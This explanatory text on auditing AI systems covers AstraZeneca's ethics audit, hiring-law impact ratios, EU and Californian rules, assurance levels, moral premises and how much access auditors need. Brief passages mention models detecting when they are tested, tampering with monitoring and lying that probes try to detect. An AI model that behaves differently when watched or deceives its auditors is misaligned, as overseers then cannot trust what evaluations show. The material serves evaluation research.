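Raji and colleagues' audit begins with a company's principles, but principles are often too vague to audit against. Mökander describes ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an organisation's or system's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The principles can come from a government, an international body or the company itself. An auditor needs "verifiable criteria" derived from these principles, but doesn't decide whether they are the right ones.

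For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) spent 12 months watching the drug company AstraZeneca prepare for and undergo an ethics-based audit, and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca was funding Mökander's doctorate. The company had published five sets of principles in November 2020, including that its use of data and AI should be fair. It then wrote a compliance document that turned each principle into commitments, such as "We endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets" under fairness.

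An auditor would struggle to prove that a company had not endeavoured. To see what is missing, consider an imaginary program that assigns patients to groups in a clinical trial:

1. The principle is that the program should be fair.
2. The commitment is to use inclusive data.
3. A verifiable claim might be that people over 65 make up at least as large a share of the program's training data as they do of patients with the disease.
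4. The evidence would be a count of the patients in the data, compared with national health statistics.
5. A named manager would have to sign the result, and could not release the program if the claim was false.

AstraZeneca's compliance document reached the second step. The third step is harder because it requires decisions that people can dispute, such as covering age but not income, or treating an equal share as enough. A company that never takes this step can't fail its audit, so it learns little from passing.

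AstraZeneca also had to decide which of its systems the principles covered. "We are not doing any AI projects," one manager objected, because the work used long-established statistical techniques. The company responded with examples instead of a definition. The principles covered an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a trial, but not a statistical test that a researcher ran while analysing data. This was practical, but it left the company without a full list of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to choose which projects to examine in depth.

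Departments also understood risk differently. Research staff, many of whom worked with patients or their data, thought of harm to patients, while sales staff thought of money and contracts. Mökander and Floridi suggest checking compliance with fixed rules the same way in every department, but adapting open-ended questions about risk to each one.

One objection to the AstraZeneca audit is that a company's procedures can be in order while its systems do harm. An outside firm examined the company's processes and staff, but nobody conducted a technical audit of any AI system. The makers of the hospital software could have passed a similar audit. They could have documented their decision to predict costs, had a manager approve it and monitored the predictions carefully, and the software would still have sent too few Black patients to the care programme.

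Mökander accepts that ethics-based auditing can't guarantee good outcomes, and wants auditors to examine a system's purpose, code and effects as well as the organisation. This proposal answers the objection only if auditors follow it. Otherwise, as Mökander warns in his thesis, announcing that a system has passed an audit may do more harm than good by giving people a false sense of security.

An audit of procedures can still find faults that testing a system would miss. AstraZeneca spent more than six months writing its principles and another year introducing them, but auditors found that some parts of the company still hadn't heard of the compliance document and that the company had no list of its AI systems.

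### Three audits of one hiring system

In *Auditing Large Language Models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) propose combining the two kinds of evidence. They want governance audits of the companies that build language models, model audits of the models before anyone adapts them, and application audits of the products that use them. Each audit's results feed into the others.

Suppose a large developer rents out a language model. A software supplier uses it to build a program that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain in New York uses the program to decide whom to interview.

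In the governance audit, auditors review how the developer manages risk, record how it built and tested the model, and establish who is responsible for what. They need access to staff, internal documents and training data. They might find that the developer's licence permits use in hiring only if a person reviews each decision, and that no employee is responsible for handling problems reported by customers. The developer's management gets the full report, and the software supplier gets the parts it needs.

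In the model audit, specialists test the model without assuming any particular use. Mökander and colleagues suggest measuring at least four characteristics:

- performance on a wide range of tasks
- robustness, or how the model handles unexpected input
- information security, or how hard it is to extract private training data
- truthfulness

Suppose the model summarises most CVs accurately but makes more mistakes with those written in unusual English. The specialists can report this weakness, but they can't yet tell whether it will lead to unjust discrimination, because that depends on the job, the applicants and the local law. Mökander and colleagues therefore leave much of the work on discrimination to the application audit.

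The application auditor first checks that the ranking program's purpose is lawful, that the developer's licence allows it, and that the supplier has dealt with the model's difficulty with unusual English. She then examines the program's effects, in simulation before launch and on real applicants afterwards. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply and the program selects 300 of the women and 500 of the men for interview, she can find this difference from the applications and results without seeing inside the model.

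Her findings go back to the developer, which may need to change the model or its documentation. The next governance audit checks whether the developer has appointed someone to receive such reports.

Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits for every company that builds and distributes language models, but would use application audits more selectively. In this example, only the application audit revealed the gap between women and men, so any selective scheme would need to include hiring. They also don't settle who should do the auditing, but list private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, charities and international organisations as options, and point out that a private firm has to stay on good terms with the companies that pay it.

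### The New York impact ratio

New York City already requires something close to this application audit. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing on 5 July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters give the tool's ranking the same weight as several other factors may therefore not be covered.

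An employer may use a tool covered by the law only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the supplier. The employer has to publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

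The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most successful group. For the supermarket's applicants:

- women's selection rate: 300 / 1,000 = 30%
- men's selection rate: 500 / 1,000 = 50%
- women's impact ratio: 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. She must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. She may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law does not require her to examine age or disability.

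Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The supermarket can publish a ratio of 0.6, well below the 0.8 threshold in the regulators' four-fifths rule, and keep using the program without breaking this law. It might still be breaking other laws against discrimination, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure as a reason to sue. The city's law requires the employer to measure and explain the result, but leaves other forums to decide whether it is acceptable.

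If only 20 women and 20 men had applied, and 6 women and 10 men had got interviews, the ratio of their selection rates would again be 0.6, but the 20-point gap between those rates would have a margin of error of about 30 points. Even with thousands of applicants, the ratio can't show whether the women and men were equally qualified.

### European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Before selling it in the EU, the supplier has to carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check that the product meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For hiring software, the supplier does this itself. It has to:

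1. verify that its quality management system complies with the Act
2. examine the product's technical documentation against the requirements
3. verify that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation
4. sign a declaration of conformity, put the CE mark on the product and enter it in an EU database

The supplier must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the product, and must keep the documents for ten years so that national authorities can inspect them. Some other systems need an outside assessor. These include certain biometric systems and many products, such as medical devices, that already needed one under other EU laws.

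These duties were due to apply to hiring software from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a more independent check, but only of online platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. LinkedIn is one of them. Each company has to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to its data and premises. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

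The auditor checks whether the platform has met its obligations under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks its service poses to fundamental rights. She gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the company has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will follow her recommendations, or why it won't and what it will do instead. It also has to publish the audit report, but can remove confidential information. The Commission can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. Although the Act would not cover the supermarket's ranking program, it comes closest of the four laws to Bovens's definition, because the company has to explain itself to a named forum that can impose a serious penalty.

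California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to the developer of the underlying model. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part.

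Developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law protects employees who report certain dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not require an independent audit, and a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by disclosing that. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so the definition would not cover a program that unfairly rejected women.

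### Faults that arise between components

Three organisations helped to produce the supermarket's ranking of applicants, and each could pass a separate audit. Critics of single-system audits argue that separate audits can hide serious faults. Suppose the supermarket uses three programs in a row, the first to filter CVs, the second to mark written answers and the third to assess recorded interviews. Each passes 50% of the men and 45% of the women who reach it.

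| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each program | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |
| All three together | 12.5% | 9.1% | 0.73 |

Each program comfortably passes the four-fifths rule, but the hiring process as a whole fails it. The supermarket could easily discover this if it kept its records in one place, but it would be much harder if three suppliers each kept their own.

Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use the word "cascade" for the combined effects of such interactions. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late. A program from another supplier classifies these as signs of a crisis, and a language model writes a response on that basis. The company ends up with a formal report on file because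 an employee mentioned a stressful moment, even though every component did roughly what its maker intended.

An auditor who tested only the finished chatbot might notice the exaggerated response but not know which organisation should correct it. Neumann and Singh argue that each organisation usually sees and controls only its own part. Releasing the language model openly would not solve the problem, because the databases, filters and instructions around it could remain secret. Their example is invented and they don't measure how often such cascades happen, but it identifies a real difficulty for accountability, because no company has to answer for the combined system even if each can truthfully answer for its own component.

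Aviation has audited how components work together since the 1960s. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, describe three conditions for these audits: the auditors are independent, they follow a traceable procedure based on a standard, and they look for faults at the level where those faults arise, so finding a fault in the whole aircraft requires testing the whole aircraft.

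To find out how far AI auditing had got, Davis and colleagues searched through 4,259 documents and found 58 that treated integration as a central part of an AI audit. They sorted the places where an audit can look for such faults into three groups, each of which has a counterpart in the hiring example:

- Between the components of one system, as when a program that reads CVs loses some employment dates and the ranking program treats them as gaps in a career.
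- Between a system and the people or organisation around it, as when recruiters accept the ranking without reading any CVs.
- Between two AI systems, as when the developer changes its language model and the supplier's ranking program begins to behave differently.

Most of this work was still at an early stage. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Some that were presented as audits of a whole system measured only the model. Only six assessed whether components were compatible, and only four whether anyone had clear authority over decisions. Nearly two-thirds divided the auditing among several groups, often without making clear who led it or who was responsible for the result. Davis and colleagues ran their search in November 2024, so it missed any audits published since.

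Aviation also shows the risk of relying too heavily on institutions. Davis and colleagues open with the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had changed the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and the pilots had not been trained to deal with its errors. Integration audits were already compulsory in the industry, but in this case people did not apply the rules thoroughly enough to a change that turned out to be critical.

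### How much assurance an audit gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole company from one part of it. For example, an auditor might test a model thoroughly but overlook a more powerful version that employees already use internally. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading developers, to help readers judge how far an audit has ruled out such errors.

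| Level | Typical length | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some internal information and the company's own statements | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Internal records, interviews across departments and repeats of some of the company's tests | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
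| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A reader could easily mistake this for a finding that the model was safe. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that she had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that managers had followed their procedure for approving the launch. These checks catch a company that was careless or reported only its favourable results.

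At both of these levels, the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving her. An auditor who repeated the official emissions tests on Volkswagen's rigged cars would have got the same false result.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher assurance levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they judged that auditors could already carry out AAL-1 audits and might be ready for AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

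The levels were designed for safety and security at frontier developers, not for discrimination in hiring, but the same information would help someone reading an audit of the supermarket's program. An impact ratio is weaker evidence if the supplier chose which applicants' records the auditor saw.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to list the conditions its conclusions depend on, such as the model's version and safety settings, and to lapse automatically when an important condition changes. If a company withholds information without good reason, they want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion instead of leaving the matter out.

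If a company could choose and pay its own auditor, she might lose the next contract by enforcing these rules. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to this arrangement, and an oversight body that could withdraw auditors' accreditation. They model this body on the board that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Several of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing, but the proposal would also make their own organisations accountable to the oversight body.

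## Whether evidence can settle a moral question about an AI system

Even an auditor with full access to a company and no reason to please it can report only what she finds. Someone still has to explain why what she found is wrong, and in doing so can easily confuse what the system does, what people think it should do, and what it actually should do.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested the housing advice that language models give. They wrote to the models as a white or a Black person moving to one of ten large American cities, and asked for five neighbourhoods from a list of 20. They scored the neighbourhoods on an "opportunity index", which adds together seven census measures, including income, rent, poverty and unemployment, each expressed in standard deviations from the average. Fifteen of the 16 models recommended neighbourhoods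 with a clearly higher index to white users. The gap was widest for Qwen 2.5 72B, an open Chinese model, at 3.21 points, or an average of nearly half a standard deviation per measure.

These figures describe what the models do, and a survey could establish what Americans think of it. It doesn't follow from the figures or from any survey that the models should behave differently, though most readers will already have drawn that conclusion.

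### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that writers on morality switch, without explanation, from what is the case to what ought to be. Philosophers usually take this as the logical point that no set of purely factual premises implies a moral conclusion. John Searle proposed an exception in 1964, arguing that if Jones promises to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay. Critics replied that this follows only if people ought to keep their promises. An auditor who proves that a company broke its own published rules also needs the premise that companies ought to keep such commitments before she can conclude that the company did wrong.

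An audit can cross Hume's gap by stating its moral premise openly. For the housing test, the argument might go like this:

1. Qwen 2.5 72B recommends neighbourhoods with a lower opportunity index to Black users than to otherwise identical white users. *(Evidence can refute this.)*
2. Moving to a neighbourhood with a lower index gives a person worse prospects. *(Evidence can refute this.)*
3. Some users follow the model's recommendations. *(Evidence can refute this.)*
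4. A housing adviser ought not to give people worse prospects because of their race. *(Evidence can't refute this.)*
5. Therefore the model ought not to make these recommendations. *(Evidence can remove the support for this by refuting step 1, 2 or 3, but can't show that it is false.)*

Anyone who doubts step 1 can check it by sending the model the same 200 prompts. Step 2 is less certain. The index counts high rents as a sign of opportunity, and a tenant on a tight budget may disagree. It also describes a neighbourhood's current residents, which is weak evidence about what will happen to a newcomer. Jung and colleagues invented their users, so they have no evidence for step 3.

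Few people would reject step 4 outright. A defender of the model is more likely to argue that it doesn't apply, because a user who mentions her race may want neighbours who share it. Much of that dispute is factual, so an auditor could investigate it by asking real users what they wanted, or by adding to each prompt that the user cares only about schools and checking whether the gap remains.

Evidence of what a moral premise implies can also lead people to change the premise, as it did for the designers of the imaginary kidney exchange, but it doesn't force them to.

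If an audit writes out each step of its reasoning, a company that rejects the audit has to say which step it disputes. The two sides in the argument over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, would have disputed the moral premise, not the figures, if the steps had been written out.

### Whether a self-driving car may consider age

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) and the public seem to disagree about a premise of this kind. The transport minister appointed the commission's 14 members, who included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. A former constitutional court judge led the commission. Rule 9 of its 20 rules bans any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable.

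*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) had meanwhile collected 39.6 million decisions through an online game in which players chose between two outcomes for a self-driving car that was about to crash. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's, so players saved the young about three times in four. The preference was weaker in a group of mostly East Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a group of mostly Latin American ones.

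Suppose an auditor runs a car's software through simulated crashes, swapping the ages of the pedestrians, and the car's choice never changes. The car passes if her criterion is rule 9 but fails if it is the players' preference. She could not learn which criterion to use by running more simulations.

The best argument for following the public's preference is that everyone who uses the roads will bear the risk, and few of them had any say in choosing the commission. Awad and colleagues add that people who reject the ethics of these cars may refuse to buy them, and would then lose whatever safety the cars offer. They also expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. The public may also have a good reason for preferring to spare children, since a child who dies loses more years of life than a pensioner does. But that reason would be just as good if only a few people accepted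 it, so it is an argument against rule 9, not for letting surveys decide.

The commission's best argument is that each person has a claim to protection that others' preferences can't reduce. Its second rule puts the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations. If cars favoured the young, every older person would know in advance that the state had allowed cars to hit her rather than someone younger, and the majority's approval would be little comfort to her.

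The commission also distinguishes a driver from a programmer. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law but may not be to blame, because a court can look back at the emergency and consider how little time the driver had to think. A programmer decides calmly, years earlier, for strangers in situations nobody has yet seen. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* carries the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies" above an interview with Christoph Lütge, a commission member at the Technical University of Munich. A critic could answer that programmers who make a car ignore age have also made a decision, but that decision doesn't rank anyone's life below anyone else's.

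Public preference can't settle a moral question by itself. Players of the Moral Machine also favoured executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people, though less strongly. Anyone who would program cars to spare children but ignore those other preferences is relying on a moral premise that doesn't come from the data. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers need not follow public opinion, provided they can explain why and are ready for the reaction. The commission's standing isn't enough either, so rule 9 has to be judged by the arguments for it.

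Evidence can still establish how far the two sides disagree. The game offered only two outcomes, so no player could tell the car to ignore age. Bigman and Gray, in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this format produced the apparent preference for unequal treatment. When they revised it, people overwhelmingly wanted cars to ignore age, gender and status, much as the commission did. Both findings could be sound, because someone might want a rule that treats everyone equally and still save the child when forced to choose. A carmaker would then have to decide which of that person's two preferences to follow.

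In *Computational ethics*, Awad and colleagues discuss programming machines with the beliefs that the public would hold if people were well informed, attentive and free of bias. Researchers working on kidney allocation have tried this by asking people which features of a patient matter, measuring how much weight they give each one, and adjusting the results to reflect what unbiased participants would choose. This is an attractive compromise, and better information might well bring the public and experts closer together. But someone still has to judge which preferences are biases, for example by deciding that favouring executives is a bias and favouring children is not.

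### Matching values and applying norms

Developers face a similar choice when they test a language model's ethics. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two tasks. In what they call the moral value problem, a model has to reproduce the judgements a given population would make, including how far people disagree. In the moral norm problem, it has to take a moral theory, identify which features of a case matter under it, and derive a verdict by valid steps.

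In the self-driving car case, a model could solve the value problem and fail the norm problem, or the reverse. A model that solved the value problem would predict that about three-quarters of players would save the young. A model that solved the norm problem could apply rule 9, which forbids considering age. The commission thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, so the car may consider the number of pedestrians but not their ages.

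Researchers often report success at the value problem as success at the norm problem. Many use moral foundations theory, in which psychologists sort moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A high score for care shows that a model treats harm as important. But a utilitarian and a follower of Kant both care about harm, and they may still disagree about whether to kill one person to save five. The utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, while the Kantian refuses to use one person merely as a means, however much harm that would prevent. The score doesn't show which answer the model would give or whether it could defend either.

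Kierans and colleagues find this substitution in the LLM Ethics Benchmark, a 2025 test. Its designers defined moral reasoning as identifying dilemmas, weighing considerations and applying principles, but based the scoring on moral foundations theory. Convenience seems to explain much of this. Researchers can give an existing questionnaire to people and to a model and compare the results, as they do with opinion surveys, but nobody has compiled an agreed dataset of what each moral theory implies in particular cases. Kierans and colleagues examined nine tests of AI morality and found none that combined a shared vocabulary of norms, an assessment of the model's reasoning and a check on whether the model identifies the relevant features.

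Even if a model applied rule 9 flawlessly on the norm problem, an auditor could conclude only that its verdict is right if rule 9 is right. The result would not be evidence against the view that children should come first.

Tests of norms can also go wrong. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a first attempt by the same team. They gave models the premises of arguments from encyclopedia articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics and asked for the conclusion, or gave them the conclusion and asked for the premises. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct answers that the model found). Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1.

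That sounds poor, but the models often listed between three and six conclusions when the answer key had one. A model that gave four conclusions, including the right one, would have a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1:

F1 = 2 × (0.25 × 1) / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4

When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to list, its score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66. With its best prompt, each of the five models in the follow-up scored between 0.65 and 0.68 overall. Choosing the best prompt after testing inflates these scores, and a single improved prompt for all five models raised the average only from 0.51 to 0.58. Still, the original scores partly measured how well each model matched an expected format it hadn't been told.

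The models did almost as well without the encyclopedia passage, and often did better. They had probably memorized these well-known arguments, which makes the test vulnerable to the facsimile problem, the possibility that a model is only imitating moral reasoning. Kierans and colleagues also had no human scores for comparison, and their automated judge agreed only moderately with a human marker (kappa about 0.52).

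### Questionnaires written for people

Both are failures of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A supporter of questionnaires could reply that psychologists have at least checked theirs on people, whereas philosophers never designed moral theories to measure anything. Jung and colleagues tested whether the psychologists' checks carry over to language models. They gave 17 models established questionnaires paired with three realistic tasks, one of which was the housing task.

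| Quality | Questionnaire | Realistic task |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 22 statements, such as "Women are too easily offended" | Writing reference letters for 24 men and 24 women |
| Racism | 8 questions about Black people's position in society | Recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users |
| Morality | 30 items on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | Advising on 227 everyday dilemmas |

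The questionnaires worked well in some ways. When the researchers reworded the items without changing their meaning, most models answered about as consistently as 144 human participants. Scores on different questionnaires were also related much as they are in people. For example, models that scored higher for sexism tended to score higher for racism, with a correlation of 0.53 (1 means identical rankings and −1 means exactly opposite rankings).

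The models did worse when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, which should make no difference. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, gave the same answer to the sexism items only 19% of the time, compared with 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The questionnaire scores also failed to predict behaviour. Across the realistic tasks, their correlations with conduct were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, so the models that looked least prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to behave worse. Within model families, larger models generally looked less racist on the questionnaire but gave more unequal housing advice. Across the four sizes of Qwen 2.5, the gap between white and Black users grew with model size, from 0.86 to 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21.

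Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women or Black people triggers a model's safety training, while an ordinary request for a letter or a flat doesn't. If so, the questionnaire measures whether a model recognises a sensitive question. A developer that relied on the score could release a model that gives discriminatory advice.

The evidence that the questionnaires fail to predict behaviour is stronger than the evidence that they predict the opposite. Only 16 models completed the realistic tasks, and with so few, chance can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.5 in either direction. Several of the models also belong to the same family, so they aren't fully independent cases.

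The realistic tasks also have validity problems. A small model that knows little about Chicago can't steer anyone towards its poorer districts, so part of the increase with model size may reflect knowledge of American cities. Jung and colleagues scored the letters by counting words associated with stereotypes. Their published list of "communal" words, meant to capture the stereotype that women are warm and helpful, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about a woman normally contains "her" many times, so if the program counted the words as listed, it would have found some sexism in almost any letter.

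### The website, the API and web search

Realistic questions can also give misleading results if the auditor tests a different version of the system from the one people use. Researchers usually test a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets their software send questions directly. But most people use a website or app, where the company adds its own instructions, moderation and web search.

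Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared answers from the ChatGPT website and the API for GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people who used ChatGPT without logging in. They took 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety. On both the website and the API, they asked each question three times with web search on and three times with it off, collecting 4,812 answers in total.

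| Correct answers | API, no search | Website, no search | API, search | Website, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Search made the answers less accurate in every case. On SafetyBench it also changed which version scored best. An auditor who used the API without search would have reported 88.5%, while a visitor to the website with search on was using a system that scored 84.4%.

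These differences are modest, and those between the website and the API on BBQ could be due to chance. Encarnación and colleagues overstate one of them when they describe the website as "roughly half as likely" to give a correct SafetyBench answer without search. In their statistical model, the *odds* of a correct answer were about half as large, but the actual rates were 85.9% and 88.5%.

The website and the API also differed in ways that the accuracy scores didn't show. With search on, the website gave inconsistent answers to 21% of the BBQ questions when the researchers repeated them. The two versions disagreed with each other more often than either disagreed with itself, so random variation can't explain the whole gap. Only 4% of the web pages they cited for a question appeared in both versions' answers. An auditor who checked the sources behind the API's housing advice would have learned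 very little about the sources that website users saw.

Refusals were also inconsistent. Four BBQ questions produced at least one refusal, but three of them did so only once in three attempts under the same conditions. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. That is a fair worry about safeguards in general, but the experiment produced only six refusals, all to multiple-choice questions about bias rather than dangerous requests.

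In the housing argument, evidence for step 1 therefore covers only the version and settings the auditor tested. Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not continue in ordinary use.

### Predicting later conduct

People who disagree about moral premises can still agree on what would show that a test works. Its scores should predict how systems later behave in real use, according to independent records.

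The study of hospital software had this kind of evidence because clinics recorded patients' illnesses for ordinary treatment, after the software had scored the patients.

The housing office that wants to recommend a chatbot to tenants could do something similar. Suppose an audit finds that the chatbot gets 15% of questions about eviction law wrong, and the office publishes this figure as a prediction. Six months later, it draws 400 questions at random from those tenants have asked, and lawyers look up each answer before they see the chatbot's. If the chatbot got 112 wrong, its error rate in use would be 28%. If the original audit also used 400 questions, the 13-point difference would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so chance would not explain it. The audit's questions may have been easier than the tenants', or the chatbot or the law may have changed.

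Researchers could use the same records to compare the rival methods. They could collect readers' ratings, audit results, consistency scores and reviews of company procedures for 50 chatbots before the chatbots went into use, then see which of the four best predicted how often each chatbot misled tenants about the law. With 50 chatbots, a correlation of about 0.3 would be distinguishable from chance. If readers' ratings predicted errors as well as the audits did, supporters of external evidence would have to admit that the cheaper ratings were good enough for this purpose. If none of the methods did better than assuming that every chatbot was average, nobody should use any of them to choose a chatbot.

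The researchers would have to set the scoring rule in advance and hide the earlier results from the lawyers. They would also need the tenants' real conversations, which are private and usually held by the developer.

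## How much an auditor needs to see

Besides tenants' conversations, an auditor might want the model's internal calculations, its training data, the company's own test results and an hour with the engineer who ran the tests. Developers resist because some of this material would help competitors, some is personal and some could help criminals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even outsiders with only a customer's access can work out features of a model's design, extract text from its training data and use its answers to train imitations.

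Auditors reply that they can't vouch for what they haven't seen. But an auditor who gets everything she asks for may be less independent. If she works in the company's offices, on its laptops and at its invitation, she has something to lose by annoying it.

### From answers to staff

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next word. An auditor of the housing chatbot could examine this process at several points.

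| Access | What the auditor sees | What she might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Questions and answers | How often the chatbot misstates eviction law |
| Grey-box | Also the probability of each word | Whether it came close to giving the opposite answer |
| White-box | Also the activations | Whether something inside the model differs when it misleads a tenant |
| Training data | The text and examples the model learned from | Whether it learned from out-of-date statutes |
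| Documents, logs and staff | Internal tests, records of use, conversations with engineers | Whether the developer knew about the mistakes before launch |

The last two rows describe different kinds of access from the others, not just deeper access. An auditor could interview a company's whole safety team without seeing any of the model's activations, and a researcher who downloads an open model can read all of its activations without learning how the company tested it.

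### Trading access for data

Most arguments about access assume that more is better. Goyal and colleagues measured how much better, and whether an auditor could make up for poor access with more questions or more computing power. Their method works like this:

1. Choose something for the auditor to find out, and a way to score how well she does.
2. Replace her with a "probe", a small neural network that receives whatever she would see. Train it on examples to which the researchers know the answers.
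3. Vary three resources: how far into the model the probe can see, how many queries it gets, and how large it is, which stands for computing power.
4. Train and test the probe at every combination of the three, 64 times each, to allow for luck.
5. Find the combinations that score equally well. If plenty of data with little access does as well as the reverse, an auditor can trade one for the other.

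Goyal and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In the first, the probe estimates the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. In the second, it must detect whether a developer has substituted one answer for another, and in the third, whether a language model is lying. They scored the last two tasks by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie (or substitution) a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

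| Task | More queries | More access | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Error falls by 4 to 10 percentage points, if the probe is fairly large | Error falls by 1 to 3 points | Error falls by 2 to 10 points |
| Spotting a substituted answer | Helps up to about 100 per model | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Rarely helps |
| Detecting lies | AUROC rises by 0.17 without activations, 0.06 with them | One layer adds 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less | Adds at most 0.035 when data is plentiful |

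The most useful resource therefore depends on the task. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of a model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it from the outputs alone and mainly needs enough of them. The bank's auditor, who had to test 1,600 people in each group to be fairly sure of a 5-point gap, would gain little from seeing inside the bank's software.

The auditor needs more than the model's answers when she asks about one applicant and the developer secretly returns the answer for another. If she sees only "approve" or "refuse", the probe does no better than chance, however many questions she asks, because either answer is plausible. Activations help because they come from processing the wrong applicant. The layer nearest the input was especially useful, probably because it retains details of the applicant that later layers discard. A developer could try to fake the activations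 too, but Goyal and colleagues expect that to be much harder than changing an answer.

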